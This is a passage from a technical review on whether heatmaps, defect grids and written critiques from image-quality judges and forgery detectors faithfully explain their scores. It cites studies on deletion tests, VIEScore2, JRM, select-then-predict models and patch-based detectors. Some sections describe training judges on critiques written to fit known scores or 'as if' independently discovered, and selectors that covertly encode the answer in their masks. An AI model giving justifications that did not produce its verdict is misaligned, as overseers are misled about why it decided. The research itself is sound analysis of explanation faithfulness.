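The detector from the first repair gave a very different result. It had called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, and no heatmap beat the random map on those photographs, because the detector's scores contained almost no evidence of forgery to locate. On fully generated photographs, 2 of 13 methods beat the random map, about what chance could produce given the number of comparisons. Most of the methods were the same as in the later test, so whether a heatmap passes depends on the detector as well as the method.

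Passing is also limited evidence. The advantages in the table are averages over all 200 edited photographs, but the selected detector flagged only 75 of them, so there was no rejection to explain for the other 125. RISE had the largest advantage on the edited photographs although only 5 of its 200 maps contained any positive evidence of forgery. This is possible because the deletion test uses only the order of the regions. The random map may also have been an easier standard to beat than the center map, whose average advantage of 0.037 was close to the 0.045 of the weakest map that passed.

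### The edge map wins the pointing game

In the pointing game, the edge drawing hit the edited area in 65.0% of the photographs, more than every method that produced a usable map for all 200, including occlusion at 60.5%. RISE's higher figure comes from the five photographs with positive evidence, which are too few to tell us much. Kuturin and colleagues attribute the edge drawing's success to their dataset, in which many of the edits were large or near the center. The center map also did well.

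The annotated areas were also imprecise. They show where the researchers asked a tool to make a change, but the tool might have changed other parts of the photograph. For edits by one of the three generators, typically about a third of the changed area was outside the requested region, and a heatmap would lose points for correctly marking those changes.

Success in the pointing game did not mean success in the deletion test. The edge map scored highest in the pointing game but failed the deletion test. One of the researchers' own methods beat the random map in the deletion test on both samples, but in the pointing game it matched the edited areas less well than random noise did.

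### A different fill reverses the result

Kuturin and colleagues repeated the deletion test with the average color instead of blur, though only on the detector from the first repair. The three maps based on regions had done worse than the random map with blur (−0.755, −0.835 and −1.055), but did better with the average color (2.359, 1.798 and 0.781).

The reversal is weak evidence that the maps were good under one fill and bad under the other. All the confidence intervals included zero, and a few photographs dominated the averages. The map that went from −0.755 to 2.359 beat the random map on only 53 of 120 photographs. The center map reversed in the same way, from −0.761 to 1.412, although it does not depend on the detector. The reversal still shows that a ranking based on one fill may not hold for another.

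The researchers did not repeat this check on the selected detector, so its results depend on blur alone, although their own rule requires more than one way of removing a region. Blur may favor occlusion in particular, because their occlusion maps also come from blurring patches. They could not use a generator to fill in removed regions realistically, because this would add the traces that the detector is meant to identify.

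They also list other limits. Sixty generated photographs are a small sample, and many of the edited ones share a background, which makes the confidence intervals too narrow. Nobody tested whether the maps help moderators. A map that fails to beat the random one may still contain information this test could not detect.

Kuturin and colleagues would still return the region ensemble's map alongside the detector's verdict. It beat the random map on both samples, matched the edited areas about as well as the center map did, and took 12.4 seconds to compute, while occlusion took 44.9. But they offer it as "a localiser, not an explanation", because a map can beat random noise in a deletion test and still misrepresent why the detector rejected a photograph.

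## Judges trained to mark defects alongside a score

Kuturin and colleagues tested maps computed from an already trained detector. A developer can instead train the judge to draw its own map, using pictures that people have both scored and marked. These maps tend to find visible flaws much better than computed heatmaps do. But the training rewards agreement with people, so the judge's score may have nothing to do with its marks.

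### Marks and scores from the same people

The approach goes back to RichHF-18K, Liang and colleagues' dataset of about 18,000 generated pictures. Three people annotated each picture. They first clicked on the flawed spots, with each click marking a disk whose radius was one twentieth of the picture's height. They then selected any words in the prompt that the picture had got wrong, and finally scored the picture from 1 to 5 for plausibility, match to the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality. The researchers averaged the three sets of disks into a heatmap and also averaged the three sets of scores.

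The annotators scored each picture just after searching it for flaws, so their marks and scores were probably connected. A model trained on their answers may not reproduce that connection. Liang and colleagues trained their model to reduce a weighted sum of its errors in predicting heatmaps, scores and misrepresented words, and no term compares the heatmap with the score.

In the version with the better heatmaps, the prompt starts with a phrase such as "implausibility heatmap" that specifies which output the model should produce. The model therefore combines the picture and the prompt separately for each output, and Liang and colleagues think this gives each task its own internal features. The same network then produces the heatmap and the score for a picture through two different calculations.

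### Boxes before scores

*ImageDoctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the same dataset to train a vision-language model that works in roughly the annotators' order. The model lists boxes around suspicious areas, then writes a few sentences of reasoning, then gives four scores. A small additional network produces the heatmaps from the picture's features and a signal in the model's text output.

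ImageDoctor's scores had an average correlation of 0.741 with the human scores, compared with 0.586 for the model of Liang and colleagues. Its heatmaps of prompt mismatches had a correlation of 0.225 with the human marks, compared with 0.212 for the Liang model. CLIP is a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. A map made from its gradient had a correlation of only 0.015 with the human marks, although this map was computed from a score.

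ImageDoctor writes its boxes before its scores, so the boxes could influence the scores, but on average the influence seems small. When Guo and colleagues replaced the boxes and reasoning with a fixed template, the correlation with human scores fell only from 0.741 to 0.729. Individual scores may have changed more than this small drop suggests, but the model can evidently get most of the information for its scores without writing any boxes.

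### Defects without an overall score

Zhang and colleagues had 112 people mark defects in 30,096 pictures and trained a detector that lists each defect with a box, a type, a written reason and an importance from 1 to 100, but gives no overall score. For visual artifacts, its boxes matched the human ones with an F1 score of 0.263 under the stricter overlap rule, close to the 0.278 people scored when they re-marked the same pictures. The general-purpose models Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored 0.200 and 0.035.

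If a service rejected every picture with a defect above a certain importance, the listed defect would be the reason for the rejection by construction. What made the detector list it would still be an open question. Zhang and colleagues built a similar link when they used the detector to train an image generator. They took a score $R$ from another model and subtracted a penalty wherever the detector had drawn a box. For one type of defect, the reward at position $(h,w)$ is

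$$R_D(h,w) = R - \alpha\, W(h,w)$$

where $W$ is the importance of the most important box covering that position, divided by 100, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. A box on the train-window hand would lower the reward there because the formula subtracts it. But the box has no effect on $R$, which comes from a model that never sees it.

### How VIEScore2 learns its grid

VIEScore2, Du and colleagues' evaluator, writes its score and its 16 by 16 grid as one piece of text, with a line for each row that contains a defect. For example, "r5: 8,9!" means columns 8 and 9 of row 5 are defective. In the training data, the exclamation mark means people had marked at least 90% of the cell, but the model's instructions describe it as a sign of a severe problem.

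The grid size is a compromise. A 16 by 16 grid leaves 6.4% of the human defect maps empty because their defects are too small to register. A 32 by 32 grid leaves only 1.5% empty but takes about four times as much text.

Du and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose vision-language model, to predict the correct answer piece by piece. They used 38,122 examples from five sources, including RichHF-18K. About 9,000 of the examples had only a score and about 8,200 had only locations, so the model learned just one of the two outputs from 45% of the examples.

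The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes four answers for the same picture, and the training makes the better ones more likely. Most of the reward comes from the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted cells and the human ones:

$$r_{\text{dice}} = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FN} + \text{FP}}$$

TP is the number of defective cells the model found, FN the number it missed, and FP the number it marked wrongly. Found and missed cells count double if they have an exclamation mark in the human grid. Suppose the six-fingered hand covers six cells, two of them with exclamation marks. The model finds four, including the two with exclamation marks, and wrongly marks three cells of sky. TP is then 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6, FN is 2 and FP is 3, so the reward is 12/17, or about 0.71.

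The full reward adds 0.3 times a score reward and 0.1 times a reward for correct formatting. The score reward is 1 minus a tenth of the distance between the model's score and the human score. If people gave the picture 4 and the model gives it 9, the model loses 0.15 out of a possible 1.4 for the disagreement. It would lose nothing extra for marking defects all over a picture that it had scored 9.

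### What the template adds

The template program turns this text into sentences. It groups touching cells, describes up to three of the largest groups, and calls scores below 5 "low" and scores of 8 or more "high". It always attributes the perceptual quality score to the cells listed as artifacts, and the semantic consistency score (how well the picture matches the prompt) to the cells listed as mismatches.

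Du and colleagues call these explanations faithful to the model's predictions "by construction". This is true in that the program cannot add a cell or change a score. But it also inserts the claim that the score was based on those cells, and it would do so even if the grid were random.

The Dice reward combines the artifact and mismatch cells before comparing them with the human ones, so the model loses no reward for listing the hand under the wrong heading. If VIEScore2 listed the sixth finger as a mismatch, the program would wrongly link it to low semantic consistency instead of low perceptual quality. The artifact cells were also more accurate than the mismatch cells, with F1 scores of 0.493 and 0.198 on pictures from RichHF-18K.

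### Agreement with people, measured separately

The table compares VIEScore2 with general-purpose models. Score correlation is the rank correlation between model and human scores on 900 pictures. Grid overlap is the number of cells that both the model and people marked, divided by the number that either marked, averaged over pictures with human marks. VIEScore2 was trained partly on RichHF-18K, though not on the test pictures, and was not trained on HAD, a collection of generated pictures with malformed people.

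| Model | Score correlation | Grid overlap, RichHF-18K | Grid overlap, HAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIEScore2 | 0.601 | 0.299 | 0.197 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.491 | 0.047 | 0.075 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.437 | 0.156 | 0.211 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 0.402 | 0.096 | 0.148 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B before training | 0.373 | 0.022 | 0.044 |

VIEScore2 agrees with people better than the other models do on most of these measures, although its lead in marking defects disappears on HAD. Its scores are also weaker on some tasks. For edits requested in words, VIEScore2 had a correlation of 0.429, compared with 0.686 for Gemini-3-Flash, though this test used just 50 pictures.

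Both kinds of figures measure agreement with people, but neither measures whether the model's marks and scores are related. A developer could combine one model's scores with another model's grids, and both figures would stay the same. The program's output would still say that the defects led to the score. A model that is good at scoring need not be as good at marking defects. Gemini-3-Flash had the second-best scores but did worse at marking defects than both GPT models.

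In *Diagnose-to-Generate*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model called ARGUS to detect distorted bodies and objects and draw boxes around them. During training, ARGUS got credit for naming the right kind of defect only if its boxes overlapped the human ones well enough. Without this rule, the model was nearly as good at detecting whether a picture had a defect, but much worse at locating it. The F1 score for detection fell from 0.832 to 0.789, while the overlap of the boxes fell from 0.754 to 0.425. The rule clearly improves the boxes, but a model could satisfy it by learning the right answer and the right place separately.

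### Better marks without better scores

VIEScore2 writes its score before it lists cells, so the score may influence which cells it lists. After writing a 4, the model might list more cells than it would after a 9. A developer could test this by replacing the 4 with a 9 and letting the model continue.

On the full test set, reinforcement learning raised the grid overlap from 0.296 to 0.324 but barely changed the score correlation, which went from 0.596 to 0.601. The correlation fell from 0.580 to 0.558 for perceptual quality and rose from 0.532 to 0.564 for semantic consistency. If the cells and the scores depend on the same processing of the picture, one might expect training that improves the cells to improve the scores as well. After the training, the model also wrongly marked defects in 85 of 115 clean pictures from one source, up from 63.

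These results give no evidence that the scores depend on the cells, but they are only weak evidence that the scores don't. The changes are small, and a correlation over hundreds of pictures can stay the same even when many individual scores change.

### Critiques written to fit a score

A judge can also learn to justify scores in words. In *Joint Reward Modeling*, Yang, Long and colleagues (2026) trained JRM, a judge of edited images, using 200,000 critiques by GPT-5. To critique how well an edit followed its instruction, GPT-5 received the original and edited pictures, the instruction and the edit's existing score from 1 to 4. It had to draw boxes around the edited regions and justify that score in detail. To critique visual quality, it received only the edited picture and the score. If the score was 3, it had to praise the picture but find and mention a specific minor flaw that fit the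 score, such as slight noise in the shadows.

JRM has one shared network with two outputs, a score and a critique. Training improves both together, but in normal use only the score output runs. A developer can switch on the critique for diagnosis, and Yang and colleagues state that it does not affect the score. The critique may therefore give a true and good reason for the score, even though it played no part in producing it.

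Learning to write critiques did make the scores better. Yang and colleagues measured how well JRM's scores agreed with human preferences after training with different kinds of text:

| Text used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.2% |
| Neutral descriptions of the pictures | 82.3% |
| Critiques assigned to the wrong pictures | 68.3% |
| Critiques written without seeing the score | 84.0% |
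| Critiques written to justify the score | 85.1% |

The critiques must contain real information about the pictures, because assigning them to the wrong pictures did so much harm. GPT-5 also wrote useful critiques without seeing the score. The shared network may well have learned to detect the flaws that critiques mention, in which case the score and the critique would often draw on the same evidence. But even if this is true of the judge in general, it doesn't establish that the flaw in a particular critique lowered that picture's score.

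Other developers also started from known answers when producing their training texts. Guo and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the human scores and copies of the picture with the flaws outlined. They asked it for plausible reasoning that would lead to those scores, with no mention of the outlines. Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro the human-drawn boxes and told it to "behave as if you discovered the issues independently". A judge trained on such texts learns to write as though its reasons came before its answer, even though the reasons in its training examples were written to fit a known answer.

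### Repairing the marked region and scoring again

To find out whether the hand lowered the train-window picture's score, someone could repair it and ask the judge again. The test needs at least three edited versions of the picture:

- one with a normal hand and everything else unchanged
- one with a repair of similar size in a place the judge did not mark, such as the garbled destination sign
- one with a repainted hand that still has six fingers

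The last version shows how much the repainting itself changes the score. If the normal hand raises the score from 4 to 8 and the other two versions stay near 4, the score depended on the sixth finger. If all three rise to 6, the editor's style may have raised the scores. Over many pictures, the average difference in score between repairing marked regions and repairing others would measure how informative the marks are about the scores.

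This test shows the judge a complete picture, whereas the deletion tests leave a gray or blurred patch that might itself look like a defect. But image editors often change more than the requested region, so the tester should copy the original pixels back everywhere else. As with deletion, repairing the hand may not change the score if the sign alone is enough to keep it low, so the tester should also repair both. Whole-number scores can also hide small effects. When Du and colleagues had VIEScore2 compare 1,000 pairs of generated pictures, it gave both pictures the same score in 415 of them.

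Yang and colleagues ran part of such a test. They chose 254 edited pictures that an outside evaluator had scored below 7, had JRM describe the faults, and passed the descriptions to an image editor. JRM's own scores then rose by an average of 0.28. But there was no comparison group, so any second edit might have produced the same rise. Pictures chosen for their low scores also tend to do better on another attempt, whatever the feedback.

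Zhang and colleagues had a better comparison, but their detector gives no overall score. Repairs guided by the detector's own marks produced the 37.55% drop in detected defects. Repairs guided by ImageDoctor reduced them by 25.81%, and an editor that received only the original prompt, with no marks, reduced them by 30.71%. Most of the improvement therefore did not require the detector's marks. Zhang and colleagues also caution that these totals do not rule out the possibility that the detector marks hands and faces regardless of their condition. Neither group compared repairs to marked regions with repairs elsewhere.

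Repairing a visible flaw may not always raise a score. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing judges on 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair were made from the same prompt, but only one had obvious artifacts. With ties counted as half, the judges scored the clean picture higher between 39% and 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The pictures in a pair also differed in other ways, which may have outweighed the artifacts. Still, an accurate mark on a bad hand doesn't show that the hand lowered the picture's score.

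A correct mark can help people fix a picture whether or not it caused the score, and Li and colleagues provide good evidence for this. They used ARGUS's boxes to train the image generator FLUX.1-dev, penalizing it in the regions where ARGUS found defects. A separate evaluator, HumanRefiner, judged 74.8% of the generator's pictures free of anomalies, up from 42.2%. In a blind comparison, people preferred the new pictures 82.5% of the time. The boxes only had to be on real defects for this purpose. But a user who needs a picture to pass the judge would still have to know what lowered its score.

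## Judges that decide from the selected region alone

A judge that writes a score and separately marks defects could reach the same verdict without the marks. Developers can also build judges whose verdict must depend on what they mark. In some, one component selects part of the input and another reaches the verdict using only that part. Others score every small patch separately, then use those scores both to form a heatmap and to compute the verdict.

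### A selector and a predictor

Researchers developed the split design for text. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, used beer reviews whose writers had also rated the beer's appearance, smell and other qualities. One network, the selector, picks out some of the words. Another, the predictor, reads only those words and predicts the ratings. Jacovi and Goldberg write the whole model as

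$$m(x) = m_p\big(m_s(x) \odot x\big)$$

where $x$ is the text, $m_s$ the selector and $m_p$ the predictor. The selector's output is a mask with a 1 for each selected word and a 0 for every other word. Multiplying the text by the mask, word by word, deletes everything the selector left out.

Lei and colleagues did not show the selector any highlights made by people. They trained both networks together to minimize

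$$\|m_p(z \odot x) - y\|^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

where $y$ contains the true ratings and $z$ is the mask. The squared term penalizes wrong ratings, the $\lambda_1$ term penalizes long highlights, and the $\lambda_2$ term penalizes highlights broken into many pieces. For appearance, the model selected about 14% of the words, and 96.3% of these were in sentences that people had labeled as being about appearance. An attention model, which weights words instead of deleting them, reached 80.6%. Like the pointing game, this measures agreement with people.

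The design's main attraction is its guarantee that unselected input contributes nothing to the prediction. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) call this "certification of exclusion" in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*. If an image judge's predictor receives only the woman's hand, the sky cannot affect what the predictor does with the hand. But the selector has seen the whole picture, so the sky can still affect whether it selects the hand.

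### Highlights that encode the answer

A predictor can learn from the position of the selected words as well as from their meaning. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a selector could classify the whole text and pass the answer to the predictor as a code, for example by highlighting the beginning of positive reviews and the end of negative ones. Training rewards accurate predictions from short highlights, which such a code can provide. A selector that marks one cell in a picture divided into 16 by 16 cells can send 256 different messages, and it needs only two for "accept" and "reject".

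To look for such codes, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict a model's decision from the mask alone, without any of the words. For the model of Lei and colleagues, the classifier was right 69.11% of the time on IMDB film reviews, where chance is 50%, and 41.4% of the time on news topics, where chance is 25%. On a third dataset it did no better than chance. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that these results don't prove that the predictor used the mask's shape. A mask could also reveal the decision without being a code, for instance if reviewers usually put their complaints at the end.

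Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, provide stronger evidence from images. One method they tested, L2X, trained a selector to choose a single pixel from a picture of a handwritten digit. The predictor named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time, although one pixel reveals very little about which digit it is.

They then trained an independent evaluator on randomly chosen sets of pixels. It could learn how the pixels relate to the digit, but not any code that arose from training a selector and predictor together. The table compares the predictor with this evaluator for L2X and three other methods. A network that saw the whole picture scored 97.8%.

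| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with the independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is close to guessing, so almost all of L2X's accuracy came from the location of the pixel its selector chose. Similarly, on chest X-rays, L2X distinguished enlarged hearts from normal ones with 75.0% accuracy, but the evaluator reached only 54.0% from the same selections.

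Jethani and colleagues' remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random selections too, so the predictor cannot learn the selector's code. They proved that under the usual joint training, if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many pixels as classes, the selector's best strategy is to encode the label, choosing at most one pixel. Retraining a network on the selected pixels, as in ROAR, would not expose the code, because the new network could learn it as well.

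A meaningless highlight can also become informative by accident. Suppose every review contains a full stop, and the selector highlights it in 80% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones. If both kinds are equally common, 80% of the full stops that reach the predictor come from positive reviews, so the predictor learns to predict a positive rating when it receives a full stop. Liu and colleagues give a hand-picked example in which the selector highlighted only a full stop and the predictor correctly rated the beer's appearance as positive.

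In another experiment, a selector chose 10% of each review at random. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy, while one trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little sentiment. The first predictor did not maintain its accuracy on new reviews, so it may have memorized many of the fragments.

### When the selector has already decided

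A highlight can consist of sensible words without showing the reason for the verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a film review, "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short", which a model wrongly classifies as negative. In their scenario, "Iran" predicts a negative review more reliably than "disappointed", which also appears in phrases such as "not disappointed". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive.

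The selector learned from highlights made by people, who avoid naming a country as their reason for disliking a film. It therefore responds to "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor treats the word as strong evidence because of when it receives it. Suppose that 100 training reviews contain "disappointed" and 60 of them are negative. If the selector passes the word on only in 40 reviews that it has already classified as negative, and 38 of those are negative, then the word comes with a negative label 95% of the time that the predictor receives it.

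Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector. A reader would think the model had made an innocent mistake by placing too much weight on "disappointed", and would never learn about its reaction to "Iran".

An image judge could make the same error. Its selector might respond to the waxy sky above the train but pass only the hand to the predictor, which would then reject the picture based on the hand alone. Repairing the sky could still reverse the verdict, because the selector might then choose a different region. A test of the design therefore has to change the unselected parts and run the selector again, instead of testing the predictor alone.

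The selector can also leave out a condition that determines which evidence counts. Suppose extra fingers are a flaw only in pictures that look like photographs. The selector could check the style and pass on the hand only if the picture looks like a photograph. The predictor would then penalize any extra finger it receives, and the style would never appear in the highlight. Jethani and colleagues tested this with artificial data in which one input determined which of the others mattered. Three jointly trained methods selected that input between 24.3% and 61.5% of the time, depending on the method and dataset, while REAL-X always selected it.

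### What readers take a highlight to mean

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that an explanation must describe a model's steps accurately and that those steps must match what readers infer from the highlight. They call this match alignment. A highlight that readers take as a summary must contain everything the decision used, and one they take as evidence must support a decision already made on the whole text.

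A select-then-predict model does not guarantee that its highlight is a neutral summary or evidence for an earlier decision. The highlight is not a neutral summary if the selector has already made the decision implicitly, and it is not evidence for an earlier decision because the official decision comes later. A selector trained without any knowledge of the task could in principle produce real summaries, but Jacovi and Goldberg knew of no model that worked this way.

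They propose a different order, called predict-select-verify:

1. The predictor classifies the whole text, giving $\hat{y} = m_p(x)$.
2. The selector proposes a highlight $h$.
3. The predictor reads only the highlighted words, and the system accepts the highlight if the answer is the same, $m_p(h \odot x) = \hat{y}$.

The selector can no longer influence the verdict, and the model loses no accuracy because it still reads the whole text. By contrast, three select-then-predict models made 12.63% to 22.23% more errors on IMDB than comparable models that read everything. Across nine datasets, the increase ranged from zero to 199%.

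The check shows that the highlight is sufficient, but a text can contain several sufficient highlights, just as a photograph can contain several sufficient regions. If "disappointed" alone is enough for a negative verdict, it passes the check even if "Iran" also influenced the verdict on the full review. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that their highlights need not include all the evidence. The predictor also has to work on fragments of text, so they included randomly highlighted inputs in its training.

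Comparing the verdict with an alternative can make the highlights more useful. In one example, a model classified a business article about faulty Siemens phones as science and technology. When it read only the body of the article, it correctly answered "business". Adding any one of "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the title brought back the wrong answer. A user who disputed the rejection of the train-window picture could similarly cover the hand until the judge accepts the picture, then find the smallest part of the hand that makes the judge reject it again when uncovered.

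### Hiding the rest of a picture

Deleting unselected words is easy, but in an image network the timing of the deletion matters. Many networks process the whole picture before applying a mask to the resulting features. By then, a feature over the hand may contain information from the sky, for the same reason that a Grad-CAM cell can draw on a wide area. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) call this late masking in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*. In their model, iFAM, one transformer processes the whole picture and selects parts of it, and another processes only the selected patches.

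In one experiment, models trained to recognize 200 bird species were tested on ordinary photographs and on birds with misleading backgrounds. Some of the masks came from a model trained on bird outlines drawn by people.

| What the classifier used | Ordinary photographs | Misleading backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 91.6% | 68.4% |
| Late mask, trained on outlines | 90.7% | 74.8% |
| Late mask, self-discovered parts | 89.1% | 76.0% |
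| Early mask, self-discovered parts (iFAM) | 90.1% | 86.1% |
| Early mask, trained on outlines | 91.4% | 88.8% |

A mask applied late in the network only partly blocked the background's influence, even when it was trained on human outlines. A user could have seen a neat outline of a bird while the background still affected the answer. Early masking largely prevented this, and iFAM lost only 1.5 percentage points on ordinary photographs compared with the whole-picture model.

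However, iFAM's selector still processes the whole image and can pick the wrong evidence. Aniraj and colleagues trained iFAM to distinguish cats from dogs using pictures in which most of the cats were indoors. When they allowed eight parts, one consistently covered indoor surroundings, and the predictor used it. The parts did make this problem visible. Removing that part without retraining the model raised accuracy on the hardest group of pictures from 78.8% to 81.7%.

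A selector trained only for accuracy can encode the class in its selection, so Aniraj and colleagues also train iFAM to find parts that look consistent across pictures. A version with a single part and without this extra training scored 80.2% on the misleading backgrounds, compared with iFAM's 86.1%. The training helps against backgrounds, but accuracy alone cannot show whether the selection still encodes the class. An evaluator like that of Jethani and colleagues would test this more directly.

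### Scores that add up patch by patch

A judge doesn't need a selector if it scores each patch separately and combines the scores in a simple way. For example, it could divide the train-window picture into four patches and give each a defect score without seeing the others.

| Patch | Defect score | Share of the total | Defect score after repairing the hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.8 | 50% | 0.1 |
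| Destination sign | 0.6 | 37.5% | 0.6 |
| Sky | 0.1 | 6.25% | 0.1 |
| Window frame | 0.1 | 6.25% | 0.1 |
| **Average** | 0.4 | | 0.225 |
| **Maximum** | 0.8 | | 0.6 |

If the judge rejects pictures with an average score above 0.3, repairing the hand is enough to get this one accepted. If it rejects pictures with a maximum score above 0.5, it will still reject this one because of the sign. The map gives the user everything needed to work out both results except the repaired hand's new score.

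Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built classifiers called BagNets that average patch scores in this way. If several changes $\delta_i$ to a picture $x$ are farther apart than the width of a patch, their effects on the score $S$ add up exactly:

$$S(x) - S\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big(S(x) - S(x + \delta_i)\big)$$

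In a BagNet, separate regions contribute independently to the decision, which most heatmaps only assume. With patches 33 pixels wide, the correct label was among the network's top five answers for 87.6% of photographs. With 17-pixel patches the figure was 80.5%, about the level of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. BagNets processed about 155 pictures per second, compared with 570 for a standard ResNet-50.

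The maps showed that BagNets often recognized a tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background. People who catch a tench like to hold it up for the camera, so their fingers often appear in the photos. The map correctly shows that the fingers raised the score, but fingers are a poor reason for identifying a fish.

Scoring patches separately also limits which flaws a judge can detect. Brendel and Bethge note that a BagNet would find more evidence of a bicycle in five unconnected wheels than in a normal photograph of a bicycle. A judge with small patches could find distorted skin, but it could not count six fingers unless the whole hand fit inside one patch.

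### When the patches see too much

Larger patches would let the judge see the whole hand, but they make its map less precise. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues demonstrated this in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) with FCDD, a detector of abnormal pictures that produces a small grid of positive numbers and adds them up to get the picture's anomaly score. They varied how much of the picture was used to compute each number, then enlarged the grids into maps and compared them with human outlines of manufacturing defects. They measured the agreement by AUC, which is 1 if every defective pixel ranks above every normal one and 0.5 for guessing.

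The AUC was 0.88 when each number depended on an area 53 pixels wide, about a sixteenth of the picture, and fell to 0.75 when each number could depend on the whole picture. The numbers added up to the anomaly score in both cases, so exact addition is not enough to make a map accurate. If every cell's number can depend on the whole picture, a defect in one corner can raise the number for a cell in another.

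The restriction lowered accuracy slightly. FCDD's AUC for recognizing unusual pictures was 0.94 on a set of ImageNet classes, while a detector with a similar training objective but an unrestricted network reached 0.97.

FCDD also exposed a shortcut. Liznerski and colleagues trained it to treat horses as abnormal, using a collection in which about a fifth of the horse photographs had a watermark in the lower left corner. In some of these photographs, the map was brightest on the watermark and dark on the horse, correctly showing that most of the anomaly score came from the watermark.

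### The most abnormal patch

Many factory inspection systems use the largest patch score instead of the sum. PatchCore, which Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, stores descriptions of patches from defect-free products in a memory $\mathcal{M}$. For each patch $p$ of a new picture, it finds the most similar stored patch and measures the distance. The basic anomaly score is the largest of these distances:

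$$s^* = \max_p\ \min_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|p - m\|$$

*Continual Visual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) describes PatchCore's score as "driven by the single most anomalous patch". This follows from PatchCore's formula, whereas VIEScore2's template included a similar claim without any evidence. If an image has two equally bad scratches, PatchCore's map shows both, unlike an occlusion map.

The map and the score do not always match exactly. The original PatchCore adjusts the largest distance according to how unusual the closest stored patch is, and it enlarges and blurs the map before displaying it. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) uses a version that skips the adjustment and averages the distances to the nine closest stored patches. Its score is the largest of the 784 patch values that form the map.

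Each of the 784 scores corresponds to a square patch 8 pixels wide, but the features describing that patch come from a larger area. Roth and colleagues combined neighboring features to give each patch more context, so a scratch can also raise the scores of patches beside it.

PatchCore produced its map and still detected defective products accurately, with an AUC of 99.6% on a standard benchmark and less than half the error of the next best method. Many factory defects are small and local, so one abnormal patch is often enough to identify them. A judge of generated pictures also has to detect flaws in how distant parts of the picture relate, such as a shadow that falls the wrong way.

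A high patch score also does not prove that the product is defective. The patch may be normal but missing from the memory, which keeps only a small selection of patches from defect-free pictures. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* reports that how sparsely the memory covers a product type predicts where human corrections help. An inspector who sees a false alarm at the marked place may therefore need to correct the memory.

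### Transformers that keep patches apart

Standard vision transformers mix information between patches in every layer. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) presents HiT, a model without most of this mixing. A separate summary token collects information from the patches, but the patches receive no information from one another or from the summary token. HiT also omits the nonlinear processing that a standard transformer applies to the summary token. The final class score is therefore a sum of contributions, one from each patch in each layer. Adding each patch's contributions across layers gives the heatmap.

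HiT's own map also did better than Grad-CAM applied to the same network, scoring 0.57 against 0.49 in an insertion test on ImageNet that started from a blank picture.

The contributions add up exactly to the score, but unlike in a BagNet, each one depends on the other patches. The summary token divides a fixed amount of attention among the patches, so removing one leaves more for the others. Suppose the hand, the sign and the sky have defect values of 9, 3 and 0, and each gets a third of the attention. They contribute 3, 1 and 0, for a total of 4. If the judge drops the hand, the sign and the sky each get half, and the total is 1.5. The hand's contribution on the map is 3, but removing the hand lowers the score by only 2.5.

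Keeping the patches apart lowered accuracy. HiT classified 75.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 81.1% for DeiT-B, a similar transformer with normal mixing. To reach 75.0%, HiT had to merge some neighboring patches; without merging, its accuracy was 71.5%. The map divides a merged patch's contribution equally among the original patches, so it cannot show which of them mattered. In a smaller version, a stronger form of merging raised accuracy from 65.6% to 75.9%, but Jeanneret and colleagues note that it mixes information between patches and so undermines the map.

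They also acknowledge that HiT shows where the decision was made but not which features the model used. If the map assigns 3 of a picture's 4 defect points to the hand, the construction guarantees that the hand added 3 points to the score. But the map would look the same whichever property of the hand the judge had penalized. In a select-then-predict judge, the reason for choosing the hand is also unknown, because the guarantee covers only what the predictor received. The selector may have chosen the hand because of something elsewhere in the picture.

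## Boxes and crops inside a model's written reasoning

A select-then-predict judge hides everything outside the selected region from its predictor. Many recent vision-language models also select regions but keep the whole image available. Before answering, these models write the coordinates of a box, receive an enlarged crop of that area, and continue their written reasoning.

A judge of this kind might first write that the hand in the train-window picture needs a closer look, and then give four numbers for the corners of a box. An ordinary program cuts out the box, enlarges it and adds it to the model's input as a second picture. The model then writes that the hand has six fingers and gives the picture 4 out of 10. Models write the corner numbers in different formats. *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026) lists pixel positions for Qwen 2.5 VL, fractions of the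 picture's width and height for Gemma 4, and whole numbers from 0 to 1000 for InternVL 3.5.

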